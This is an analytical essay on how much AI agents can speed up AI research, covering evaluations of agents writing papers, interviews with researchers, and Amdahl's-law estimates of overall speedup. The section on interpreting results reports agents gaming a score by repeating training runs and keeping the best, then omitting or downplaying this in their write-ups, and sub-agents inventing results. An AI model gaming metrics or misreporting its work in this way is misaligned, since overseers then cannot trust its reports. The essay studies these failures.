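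They rejected both. The personas paper scored 2 out of 6 and the tables paper scored 1, the lowest possible mark. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for things like a bug in the software that ran the agents, an extended deadline and a request for clearer writing. Of 11 collaborators who had made predictions beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but the papers failed for other reasons.

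### Having ideas and choosing between them

Researchers usually have more ideas than they have time and compute to test, so much of the skill lies in guessing, before there is any evidence, which ones are worth testing.

Agents can already propose sensible first hypotheses. In the shadow evaluations, both original authors found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first approaches. The agents struggled once those hypotheses failed. David Africa, who co-wrote the personas paper, observed that the agent's ideas "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

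InnovationEval was harder because the idea also had to work. GPT-5.6 Sol's method appeared to achieve 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, and part of the gain came from repeated runs rather than the method. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye estimated the figure at 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

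SDPO is an idea that worked well enough to publish, and most human projects produce nothing as good, so Sol's score doesn't mean that it is 15% as good as a human researcher. Fable 5's result may also understate its abilities. Kirgis and colleagues left the model out of their study because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI R&D. If the same limits applied in InnovationEval, Anthropic's staff may get better results from it than outsiders can.

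By the time Owen and Bye finished, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. These models no longer had to invent the method, but they still didn't match the published result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Its write-up didn't mention SDPO, although the model had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly. The older Fable 5 didn't match the published result either, even when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper.

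Fable 5.1's decision to give up shows how hard it is to separate ideas from execution. SDPO works, so the bad results most likely came from a mistake in the implementation. But a researcher who tries an unfamiliar method and gets a bad result has to decide whether to doubt the method or the code, and no test can settle the question. People learn to make this decision partly by giving up too early or too late on earlier projects.

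OpenAI's experience is more favourable to AI. For its November report, the company interviewed researchers about where their ideas came from. According to The Rundown AI, they said people had come up with the ideas that OpenAI sampled from the work behind GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pre-training. Interviewees still criticised agents' research judgement, but one had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

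This is weaker evidence than a test, because "helped" could mean that Codex had the idea or that it drew the chart where a person noticed something. A company that sells agents also has an interest in such stories. But the interviews are about real work on a leading model, where an agent can use the company's code and past experiments, and a researcher can reject its bad suggestions. An agent tested alone has none of this. So AI may be useful for ideas well before it can run a project on its own.

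Academic scientists already divide the work this way. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate when they were looking for a research direction, but when working on a specific question they usually supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or judge it. The study covered seven fields, from biology to computer science, but did not measure how good the AI's suggestions were.

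### Designing an experiment and knowing when to drop it

A good experiment could change the researcher's mind. It needs a fair comparison, data that resemble the cases she cares about, and enough data to distinguish a real effect from noise.

The agents in the shadow evaluations did this badly. They tested reasonable ideas on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, and dropped the ideas when the results were poor. An agent that abandons each idea after one small test will throw away many good ones. Suppose a new method raises a model's accuracy from 70% to 75%, and an agent tests the old and new methods on 100 separate examples each. More than a fifth of the time, the new method will by chance score no higher than the old one. With 2,000 examples each, this would almost never happen.

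The agents started with their most ambitious idea and worked down, so rejecting ideas too easily left them with their weakest. The personas agent planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours. After five hours it had some positive results from one method, and it never tried the others. The tables agent rejected all six ideas it considered within fourteen hours, then spent the rest of the week on a paper arguing that the approach couldn't work. Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to explore for at least a set amount of time, because agents in earlier trials had also settled too soon.

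Neither agent started over, though both could have given the question to a fresh copy of the model that knew nothing of the failed attempts. The setup may have discouraged this, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure, so a negative result was the easiest thing to write up. But both agents still had more than half of their $3,000 left when they finished, and one declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own AI reviewer had rejected it.

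Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether Opus 4.8 or the software around it had caused the problem. Sol made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. Most of the money was gone by the time it began testing its best candidate on a larger scale. It chose better data, including a real example of the kind of change it was trying to detect, but its experiments were still too small and it contributed nothing new.

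Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which could have affected the design and their reading of the results. The original papers also took far longer and far more computing to produce. More time probably wouldn't have helped the agents, since they didn't use all the time they had.

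### Interpreting results

In the hypothetical mathematics project, the researcher had to ask whether her three extra points came from chance, leaked test questions or a real improvement. Analysis consists largely of looking for reasons to doubt a result, especially when it is the one the researcher hoped for.

Agents can do this well. When the tables agent got a result that seemed to overturn its negative finding, it checked the statistics and found an error. The personas agent ran a demanding test of a rival method and, when the rival did better, gave up its main claim. In five cases, copies of the model working on part of a project invented or misreported results, and the agent in charge caught all five. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their experiments to make a paper more attractive.

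In InnovationEval, however, when their methods didn't help, both agents exploited chance by repeating almost identical training runs and using the best scores. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of about one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method does nothing. Both agents recognised in their logs that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its repeats out of its write-up.

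The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, behaved well in one study and badly in the other. In its attempt at the tables question, it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported that they had failed. The difference may be due to the agents' goals. InnovationEval asked for a higher score, which a lucky run can produce, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper that would satisfy a critical reviewer. If so, a company that measures how reliable an agent's analysis is on one kind of task can't assume that the figure holds for other kinds.

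Honest reporting also doesn't guarantee a good interpretation. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the tables paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed. That conclusion wouldn't follow even if every result were correct.

Kirgis and colleagues had the agents send their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They seem to have treated the fatal objections like any others on a long list, and they gave too much weight to the one outside tool that reviewed their early drafts favorably.

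This suggests that AI may be better at recognising poor research than at doing good research. If so, companies could use AI reviewers to train better AI researchers, much as they use automatic tests to train better AI programmers. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Someone would have to test AI reviewers on good papers too to find out whether they can tell good research from bad.

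For now, people have to check the agents' analysis, which takes time. OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematical results from an internal model gives some idea of the work involved. Many of the proofs had formal versions, which a computer can check, but The Rundown AI reports that the company still withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. An AI experiment has no formal version, so checking it may mean running it again.

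### Reading and writing up

To read prior work well, a researcher has to find what is relevant, notice where it contradicts her plans and decide how much to trust it. Agents are good at finding relevant work, and both original authors in the shadow evaluations were impressed by the agents' literature reviews. But the agents used little of this reading in the finished papers. The agent's personas paper had 16 references, compared with 52 in the original, and the agent's tables paper had 36, compared with 69. The agents also engaged only shallowly with the work they cited.

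Scientists find AI useful for reading and writing. Liao and colleagues found that these tasks made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. Scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise. But message counts don't measure the time saved, and university scientists may read and write more papers than staff at an AI company.

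Some of the time savings may also have a downside. A researcher who reads a one-page summary instead of ten papers saves most of a day, but she may miss an odd detail in one of them that would have led to her next idea, and nobody would record that loss.

The agents had trouble writing up their work, though this looks like the easiest of these activities for a language model. They produced complete, typeset papers, but the writing was so hard to follow that Kirgis and colleagues asked for a rewrite before sending the papers to the reviewers. Even after the rewrite, Nguyen found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important". The personas paper had no charts or diagrams in its main text, compared with 15 in the original, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough for rejection without review. The agents could write sentences well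 enough but struggled to decide what mattered, which is part of analysis. AI may therefore save a lot of time, but mainly for researchers who already know what they want to say.

### Coordination

There is almost no evidence on how well AI coordinates research among people. Coordination means knowing what other teams are doing, deciding who gets the next thousand chips, persuading a sceptical colleague and noticing that two groups are about to run the same experiment. It depends on trust and informal conversation. There is no published success rate for it, and neither InnovationEval nor the shadow evaluations tested it, because each agent worked alone on its project.

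The closest evidence on coordination comes from agents managing copies of themselves. In one case, the agent in charge of a paper caught five false reports. This is useful, but the copies had no competing projects or careers. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities. Colleagues ask each other fewer technical questions, but these are only a small and unusually factual part of communication.

AI could reduce the need for coordination even if it isn't good at coordinating. A team of ten has 45 pairs of people who might need to talk, while a team of five has only 10. If agents let five people do the work of ten, much less communication is needed. But the company may instead keep all ten people and run twice as many projects, which would create more results to share and more competition for the same chips. Any estimate of the speedup for coordination is therefore a guess, and could reasonably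 be below one, meaning that AI slows coordination down.

### The dispute over research judgement

Researchers disagree mainly about whether AI will soon acquire the judgement these activities require. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were in universities, and the rest were at other companies or nonprofits. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, finding some through papers and workshops on self-improving AI and others through personal contacts and recommendations. People who take self-improving AI seriously were probably more likely to accept.

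Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, reports that 12 of the 21 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected current trends to continue until AI could match the labour of human AI researchers. But 16 of the 25 interviewees expressed doubt at some point that AI improving AI would be self-reinforcing, so at least three people must have expressed both views. The views are compatible, because someone can expect AI to do a researcher's job and also expect each further improvement to be harder to find than the last.

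University researchers were more sceptical than researchers at AI companies. Interviewees suggested that less sceptical people are more likely to join these companies, that employees have seen progress exceed expectations at first hand, and that the companies have reason to exaggerate. Of these explanations, only first-hand experience would make the companies' researchers better forecasters.

The main argument that judgement will resist automation is that feedback on it is slow and incomplete. A computer can check a program in seconds, but a research direction may take months to succeed or fail, and nobody learns how the directions a team rejected would have turned out. Some of Field's interviewees argued that there is little data for learning how to have groundbreaking ideas, and no set of correct answers to grade them against. Even veteran researchers can't reliably pick such ideas in advance.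 The shadow evaluations fit this argument well, since the agents did the work that could be checked and failed at the rest.

The difficulty veterans have in choosing ideas can also be a reason to expect automation, since if experienced people often choose badly, AI doesn't need to choose very well to replace them. Toner and colleagues note that AI companies are well placed to collect data on how their own research works. A model could learn from thousands of past experiments which kinds of idea tend to succeed. AI has already produced new mathematics, so the claim that models can't have new ideas looks weak. It remains uncertain how well they can choose ideas when no proof will show whether the choice was right.

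A company might also need less judgement if experiments became cheap enough. Good judgement helps a researcher avoid tests that would fail, but this matters less if agents can run those tests very cheaply. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents beat human experts by trying many variations against a fixed score, without needing to know which would work. In one case, the agents trained a small language model faster.

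Suppose one in five of a good researcher's ideas works, but only one in twenty-five of an agent's. To find twenty that work, she has to test 100 ideas and the agent has to test 500. If each test takes 100 GPU-hours, she uses 10,000 and the agent uses 50,000. The extra compute might be worth paying for in small experiments, since her time is expensive, but it would be far from worth it in tests on large models, where a single run can cost more than she earns in a year.

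The agent also gets more false positives. If 5% of useless ideas pass a test by luck, and all the good ones pass, the researcher and the agent both end up with 20 good ideas, but the researcher has 4 bad ones and the agent has 24. Repeating the agent's 44 successful tests would remove nearly all the bad ideas with little extra work. But this works only if the agent uses the repeats to look for mistakes, and in InnovationEval the agents repeated tests hoping for a lucky result.

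So far, cheap experiments haven't replaced judgement at the companies. Grendel1209 noted that experiments per researcher at OpenAI have nearly plateaued, which would be odd if the company had found that it could test everything. InnovationEval gave agents a clear score and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and they still found little, though a larger budget might have helped. How far extra experiments can make up for poor choices depends on how easily one activity can substitute for another, and that depends on the whole research process, not just on AI's abilities.

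Toner and colleagues describe four ways in which automation could proceed, and judgement has a different role in each:

- Explosion: AI takes over one activity after another, including judgement, and each gain speeds up the next.
- Fizzle: AI takes over more and more of the work, but improvements become so hard to find that progress levels off anyway.
- Amdahl's law: some activities, such as devising whole research programmes, stay with people and limit the pace.
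- Expanding pie: people keep finding new kinds of contribution that AI can't yet make, so they remain central even if progress is fast.

Therefore, even if we knew whether AI can acquire good judgement, we would not know how fast AI will improve. Progress could either explode or fizzle out even if AI had excellent judgement.

The failures in the 2026 tests are good evidence that the agents then available couldn't run a research project alone, but much weaker evidence about what agents will be able to do in the next few years. Neither study tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's researchers say Codex helped develop. Toner and colleagues also warn that outsiders may see little sign of progress on the top rungs of the ladder until shortly before full automation. They suggest comparing how much compute a company gives to experiments designed mainly by AI with how much it gives to those designed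 mainly by people. Because compute is limited, how a company allocates it is better evidence of its confidence in its agents' ideas than its praise for them.

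## Amdahl's law applied to a research week

Even without knowing how good AI will become at choosing ideas, we can use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster research would go if AI sped up only the other activities. Gene Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, argued that adding processors to a computer would help less than many people hoped, because part of the work has to run one step at a time.

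### Deriving the rule

Suppose a piece of research takes T hours of people's time without AI. An activity with a time share of f takes fT of those hours. If AI makes the activity s times as fast, it now takes fT/s hours. Adding up these hours for every activity gives the new total, and the overall speedup is the old total divided by the new one. T cancels out, which leaves:

overall speedup = 1 / Σ(fᵢ/sᵢ)

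The Σ means "add up over all the activities", and the small i stands for each activity in turn. The shares have to describe the work before AI and add up to 1. An activity that AI doesn't affect has a speedup of 1, and one that AI slows down has a speedup below 1.

Averaging the activity speedups can give an answer that is far too high. Suppose a researcher spends half her time on coding, which AI makes nine times as fast, and half on analysis, which it doesn't affect. The average speedup is five, but Amdahl's law gives 1.8. The work can't go even twice as fast, because the analysis alone still takes half as long as the whole job used to.

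Jones identifies three factors, which are the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. The first two correspond roughly to f and s. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed value for the third, because it adds up the hours of every activity, so extra coding cannot make up for missing analysis.

### An illustrative week

The hours and speedups in this table are illustrative, not measured. They loosely follow the evidence: engineering takes far longer than planning, agents are good at monitoring runs, and there is little sign yet that AI saves time on choosing ideas or coordinating people.

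| Activity | Hours before AI | Activity speedup | Hours with AI | Share before AI | Share with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and debugging | 16 | 4 | 4.0 | 40% | 20% |
| Running and monitoring | 6 | 5 | 1.2 | 15% | 6% |
| Analysis | 6 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 15% | 20% |
| Ideation | 4 | 1 | 4.0 | 10% | 20% |
| Reading | 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 7.5% | 10% |
| Coordination | 5 | 1 | 5.0 | 12.5% | 25% |
| Total | 40 | 1.98 | 20.2 | 100% | 100% |

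The week's work now takes 20.2 hours, so the overall speedup is 40/20.2, or 1.98. The researcher would probably still work 40 hours and get nearly twice as much done. The formula assumes that she divides the extra time among the activities in the same proportions as before, though people may well do more of whatever has become faster to do.

AI makes the first two activities more than four times as fast, cutting their total time from 22 hours to 5.2. The other four only drop from 18 hours to 15, and they now take up about three quarters of the remaining 20.2 hours of work.

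Better coding agents would therefore help less than one might expect. If coding and debugging took no time, the week's work would still take 16.2 hours, and the overall speedup would rise only to 2.47. If AI eliminated that time but helped with nothing else, 24 hours would remain and the speedup would be 1.67, less than the 1.98 she gets from partial help with four activities.

Coordination still takes five hours, but its share of the work has risen from 12.5% to about 25% because the other work now takes less time. Someone looking at a survey of her current hours might wrongly conclude that the company has started holding too many meetings.

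The overall speedup depends heavily on the inputs. If AI only doubled the speed of coding, it would be 1.65. If coding had originally taken 24 hours instead of 16, with the other activities shrunk in proportion, it would be 2.38. If faster research gave her so many results to discuss that coordination grew from five hours to seven, it would fall to 1.80. A plausible change to one uncertain input could therefore put the estimate anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.4, and the table has a dozen such inputs.

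The new shares show where further improvements would help most. Coding and analysis now take four hours each, so doubling the speed of either would save two hours, even though coding used to take almost three times as long as analysis. Doubling the speed of coordination would save two and a half. For small improvements, making an activity 1% faster speeds up the whole week by 1% times the activity's current share. As AI speeds up an activity, its share shrinks, and so does the benefit of speeding it up further.

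The same arithmetic can apply to the algorithms that researchers are trying to improve. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider a training method with two necessary processes, only one of which AI helps to improve. If the method's total compute is the sum of what the two processes use, progress on the easier one produces a "growth spurt" that stalls once the other uses nearly all of the compute. They also warn that human labour could similarly limit progress if agents can help with only some parts of the research.

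### Ceilings

If AI speeds up only the activities that originally took a share f of the time, the rest still takes 1−f of the original time, however fast those activities become. The overall speedup therefore can't exceed 1/(1−f).

Amdahl originally argued for a ceiling of this kind. In the programs of his day, about 40% of the instructions were data-management "housekeeping", which seemed to have to run in sequence. He thought designers might halve this overhead in a specialised machine, but were very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Halving it leaves 20%, which caps the speedup at five times, and cutting it to a third leaves about 13%, which caps it at 7.5 times. Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times the speed of a sequential machine.

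To make work go k times as fast, AI has to remove 1−1/k of the original time, because the work then takes 1/k as long. Doubling the pace means removing half of the original hours, and a tenfold speedup means removing 90%. One of Owen's interviewees thought that a gain of 20 to 50% was the most an AI assistant could offer. That would require removing a sixth to a third of the original time, or about 7 to 13 hours of a forty-hour week.

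A tenfold speedup would cut the week's work to four hours. Ideation alone takes four hours in the illustrative week, so if AI did not speed it up, everything else would have to take no time. A hundredfold speedup would require removing only another 3.6 hours, but all of them would have to come from ideation.

By these rules, the interviewee who thought an agent could automate 60% of their time would get a speedup of at most 2.5, and only if the agent needed no supervision. If explaining the work and checking it took a tenth as long as doing it by hand, the speedup would be about 2.2.

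The speedup is far smaller for the interviewee who expected such an agent to save only hours or days per project. Saving three days out of sixty gives a speedup of 60/57, or about 1.05. A better agent can't raise it much, because the work it speeds up takes so little of the project's time. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives a similar example from science in general. If reviewing the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project, doing them a hundred times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%.

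Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI R&D work. If that is a share of the hours people would need without AI, the speedup is at most 1/0.74, or 1.35. If supervising Claude takes a fifth of the time people would have needed to do that work themselves, the 26% shrinks to about 5%, and the speedup is 1.26.

The calculation assumes that the other 74% of the work is unchanged, so its result isn't a ceiling for Anthropic as a whole. Claude also does large pieces of most of that work, which puts it at level 3 of the automation scale. If 64% of all the work is at level 3 and takes a third less time, the overall speedup rises to about 1.73. The work that AI only helps with can therefore matter more to the overall speedup than the work it leads.

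### Counting review time

An activity's remaining hours have to include the time people spend instructing the agent and reviewing its work. In the illustrative week, the four remaining hours of coding might be one hour of writing instructions and three hours of checking code. Counting only the instructions would make coding appear sixteen times as fast and raise the estimated overall speedup from 1.98 to 2.33.

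Review also limits how much time a better agent can save. If the agent wrote its code instantly and needed no instructions, but the researcher still spent three hours checking it, the overall speedup would be 2.08. It would reach 2.47 only if she spent no time on review either.

muratbuffalo (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a blog post about a paper on AI coding tools, compares generated code and human review to the tyres and chassis of a car. A factory that makes tyres a hundred times faster doesn't produce any more cars until it speeds up the chassis. The paper puts the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing review. (Zero would mean that it couldn't replace review at all.)

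An estimate based only on the person who used the agent will miss the hours a colleague spends reviewing the agent's work. If a team merges eight times as much code as in 2024, as the typical engineer at Anthropic does, and still reads every line at the same pace, two hours of review a week become sixteen.

Anthropic has a Claude reviewer read proposed code changes before they can merge. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Those bugs had got past Anthropic's engineers, so the automated reviewer is a useful extra check. But to know how much human review it could replace, the company would also have to measure how many of the bugs that people catch would be caught by the reviewer too.

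Amdahl's law also applies within an activity. Suppose an agent does twelve of the sixteen coding hours eight times as fast, but can't help with the other four, which involve an unfamiliar system. Coding then takes 5.5 hours, an activity speedup of 2.9. Someone who looked only at the tasks given to the agent would enter 8 in the formula instead of 2.9. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) raises a similar objection to an estimate of AI's effect on the whole economy. Claude may do the tasks people bring to it five times as fast, but it probably wouldn't speed up all the other work in the same category as much.

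### Time shares measured after AI help

The most common mistake in these calculations is to treat today's shares of time, which AI has already changed, as the shares from before AI.

Today's shares need a different formula. Suppose an activity takes a share p of people's current time, and AI has made it s times as fast. For every hour people now work, they spend p hours on this activity, which would have taken ps hours without AI. The remaining 1−p hours would have taken just as long as they do now. So:

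overall speedup = ps + (1−p)

For example, suppose coding takes 20% of today's forty-hour week and AI makes it four times as fast. Without AI, the eight hours of coding would have taken 32, and the other 32 hours of work would not have changed, for a total of 64. The speedup is therefore 64/40, or 1.6. Coding's original share was 32/64, or 50%, and putting that into Amdahl's law also gives 1.6. Using today's 20% would wrongly give 1.18.

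METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) includes an example that correctly calculates a speedup from current hours. A researcher spends four hours coding with Claude Code and four hours in meetings. If the agent makes coding four times as fast, the day's work would have taken twenty hours without it, so the speedup is 2.5. Misreading the equal split as her day before AI would give 1.6.

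When AI affects several activities, the overall speedup calculated from today's time shares is Σpᵢsᵢ, the average of the activity speedups weighted by current time. Shares from before AI require the ordinary formula instead. In the illustrative week, both formulas give 1.98 when used with the right shares. Using today's shares in the ordinary formula gives 1.42, which is 28% too low, and using pre-AI shares in the weighted average gives 2.91, which is 47% too high, even though every underlying measurement is correct.

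The formula for today's shares puts no ceiling on the overall speedup, so its result is very sensitive to errors in the activity speedups. In its transcript analysis, METR had an AI model estimate how long seven of its technical staff would have needed without AI for their Claude Code tasks from January 2026. Comparing these estimates with the time the staff actually spent gave savings factors from about 1.5 to 13. If someone now spends half the day on such tasks and gets no help with the rest, a factor of 1.5 implies an overall speedup of 1.25, and a factor of 13 implies 7. If such tasks had instead taken half the day before AI, the same factors would imply 1.2 and 1.86.

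The model's estimates were, on average, within a factor of two to three of the staff's, and mostly too high. In the half-day example, if the true savings factor were 5 instead of 13, the overall speedup would be 3 instead of 7. METR treats the factors as soft upper bounds and concludes that the staff's real gains were probably much lower.

Even the right formula can give a misleading answer if people have changed what they do. In METR's example from *Task Substitution and Uplift*, a software engineer writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed code changes) a day, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time each pull request takes, but the engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, and so writes eight pull requests instead of four.

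With AI, the engineer could finish the old day's work in six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.33. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a speedup of 1.5. Both figures are correct, but they measure different sets of tasks. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show in *Formal Uplift* that, under certain assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two. The higher figure counts each of the four extra pull requests as the full hour it would have taken without AI, though the engineer may not have thought it worth an hour. Epoch AI likewise treats the time saved on code written with AI as an upper bound, because without AI engineers would have built less or built something different.

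The two formulas give very different results for the 26% of Anthropic's work that Claude leads. If AI makes that work five times as fast and doesn't change the rest, the overall speedup is 1.26 when the 26% is a share of the hours needed without AI, and 2.04 when it is a share of current hours. An outsider who doesn't know which hours Anthropic used can't tell whether AI-led work has made the company's research about a quarter faster or about twice as fast.

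### Published estimates

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) used this kind of reasoning in *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanies the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop, to estimate the effect of a "superhuman coder". This AI would do the coding tasks in AI research as well as the best human engineer but thirty times as fast, and a company could afford to run thirty times as many copies as it has researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that this would make coding about a hundred times as fast, but estimated that research would speed up only about fivefold, because people would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

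If coding were the only activity that sped up, and it became a hundred times as fast, it would have to make up about 81% of the original work to produce that fivefold speedup (solving 1/((1−f) + f/100) = 5 for f). That is more than 32 hours of a forty-hour week, and none of the evidence on researchers' time suggests that coding took so much of it. At the 40% in the illustrative week, the overall speedup is only 1.66. Adding the time for running and monitoring experiments, which Kokotajlo and Lifland also class as implementation, raises the share to 55% and the speedup to 2.2.

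For a fivefold speedup, the other activities in the illustrative week would also have to become about 2.3 times as fast. This is conceivable, since Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a superhuman coder to have some research judgement too. They also think that instant coding would change how a company organises its projects. Teams now take turns using the chips, with one running experiments while another writes code. If nobody had to wait for code, a company could put more of its people and chips into its best projects. Amdahl's law can't represent this benefit, because it assumes that the company does the same work in the same way.

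The fivefold figure also measures how much faster AI software improves, with training compute held roughly fixed, rather than hours saved. The time-share calculation can therefore test whether the estimate is plausible, but it can't correct it. It suggests that most of the fivefold speedup would have to come from effects other than faster coding, which are harder to estimate. The forecasters acknowledge that they rely heavily on intuition. In a later update, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), they expected smaller speedups from AI that falls short of full automation. This was a significant reason they pushed back their forecast for the full automation of coding by about three to five years.

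Anthropic makes a similar but looser argument in *When AI builds itself*. Even if Claude never learns good research judgement, people could spend most of their time setting directions, a "single-digit fraction" of the work, while Claude handles the rest. If setting directions was 9% of the original work, the maximum speedup would be about 11 times, and if it was 5%, 20 times. Anthropic also quotes Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration. Taken literally as shares of time, those figures would allow at most a hundredfold speedup.

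These ceilings are so high because the argument assumes Claude does everything except set directions. In the illustrative week, ideation takes 10% of the time, which is close to Anthropic's figure. But if people also have to do the analysis and coordination themselves, at the original pace, the share AI can't speed up is 37.5% and the ceiling is 2.7. Whether research could go twenty times as fast or less than three times as fast depends much more on who interprets the results and talks to colleagues than on how long it takes to choose a direction.

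Some estimates exceed the ceiling. In the economy-wide study that METR criticised, Tamkin and McCrory found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%. Under Amdahl's law, the gain would be about 10%, and no more than 12% even if those tasks took no time. Tamkin and McCrory estimated about 17%. They assumed that people do more of a task when it takes less time, whereas Amdahl's law keeps the list of tasks fixed.

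The rule is harder to meet at the very large speedups that Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast for later systems. They expect an AI that matches the best human researchers, but works faster and in many copies, to speed up progress 25 times, and a far better one 250 times. A 250-fold speedup would reduce forty hours of work to less than ten minutes. If people still had to do even half an hour of the original week's work, that speedup would be impossible.

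In the online forum thread *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, one commenter imagined AI research as 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is superhuman at 190 of them but no help with the other ten, those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most a hundred times as fast. Another commenter replied that an AI that only matched people at those ten activities could still do them thirty times as fast, which would raise the maximum speedup to 3,000 times.

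Both calculations are right, but the commenters disagree about what it means for AI to be bad at an activity. The first meant AI whose work is too poor to use. If it chooses bad experiments, choosing them thirty times as fast doesn't help, and people have to keep choosing at their own pace. The second was thinking of AI that had already matched the best human researchers at everything, so only its speed was in question.

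The thread originally suggested that Amdahl's law might favour AI, because one activity that people are unusually bad at could hold them back. In one commenter's example, 199 activities take people a year each and one takes them a hundred years. An AI that is half as fast as people at some of the 199, but a hundred times as fast at the long one, could finish in two years instead of a hundred. This only works if all the activities can happen at the same time, so that the slowest one determines the total. If they had to happen one after another, people would need 299 years, and an AI that was half as fast at all 199 would need 399.

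A single researcher's hours add up in this way because she can't debug a program and interpret a result at the same time. A company's projects overlap much more. The company can finish sooner by running activities in parallel, even if nobody works faster, and a sum of working hours won't show the time saved.

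## When the mix of work changes and when compute sets the pace

Amdahl's law assumes that research needs its activities in fixed proportions. In practice, people do more of an activity when it takes less time. With faster coding, a researcher might write an experiment in two independent ways to check that they agree, or test a hunch that was never worth a day of coding. If this extra work has any value, Amdahl's law understates how much AI has helped her.

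The law also counts only people's hours, and an experiment that runs for a week uses hardly any of them. Including the extra work raises the estimated speedup, but the wait for computing power lowers it and can have a far larger effect.

### A rule for a changing mix

Economists measure how easily one thing can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). Suppose the time needed for a given amount of coding falls by 1%, while analysis takes as long as before. A researcher who divides her week sensibly will then do σ% more coding relative to analysis. If σ is 0, she keeps the two in the same proportions. If it is 1, she does just enough extra coding for it to take the same share of her week as before. Above 1, coding takes up a larger share of her week.

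With the same σ between all activities, the rule is:

overall speedup = (Σ fᵢ sᵢ^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

Here fᵢ is again an activity's time share before AI, and sᵢ is its activity speedup. Setting σ to 0 makes both exponents −1, which gives 1/Σ(fᵢ/sᵢ), or Amdahl's law. At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but as σ approaches 1 the result approaches a weighted geometric mean, which is the product of the speedups, each raised to the power of its time share. At σ = 2 the result is the ordinary weighted average of the speedups, which is the wrong way to combine them under Amdahl's law.

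The table applies the rule to the illustrative forty-hour week, in which coding originally took 16 hours and coordination 5.

| σ | Overall speedup | Weekly hours of coding and debugging with AI | Weekly hours of coordination with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.19 | 11.8 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 2.43 | 16.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 22.0 | 1.7 |

The hours help check whether the speedups are plausible. To reach a speedup of 2.91, the researcher would have to cut her coordination from five hours a week to less than two and make up for it with more code, which is hard to believe of anyone who works in a team.

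METR's software engineer kept spending half the day on pull requests after AI halved the time each one took, as if σ were 1. The rule then gives a speedup of 1.41, between 1.33 for the old day's tasks and 1.5 for the new day's. This estimate still assumes that the extra pull requests were worth writing.

For modest speedups like these, σ matters no more than the other uncertain inputs, but it matters a great deal when one activity becomes extremely fast. If coding takes 40% of the original week and becomes 100 times as fast, and nothing else changes, the overall speedup is 1.66 at σ = 0, 2.4 at σ = 0.5 and 6.3 at σ = 1. The fivefold speedup that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected from a superhuman coder requires a σ of about 0.9.

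### How little is known about σ

There is hardly any direct evidence on how well research activities replace one another, so the values below come from work on whole economies, not from observing AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses 0.61 in its model of AI research, with a range from 0 to 0.83. That value comes from Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the whole economy. Similar models use 0.5 to 0.67, based on how labour and capital, such as machinery, replace each other across entire economies.

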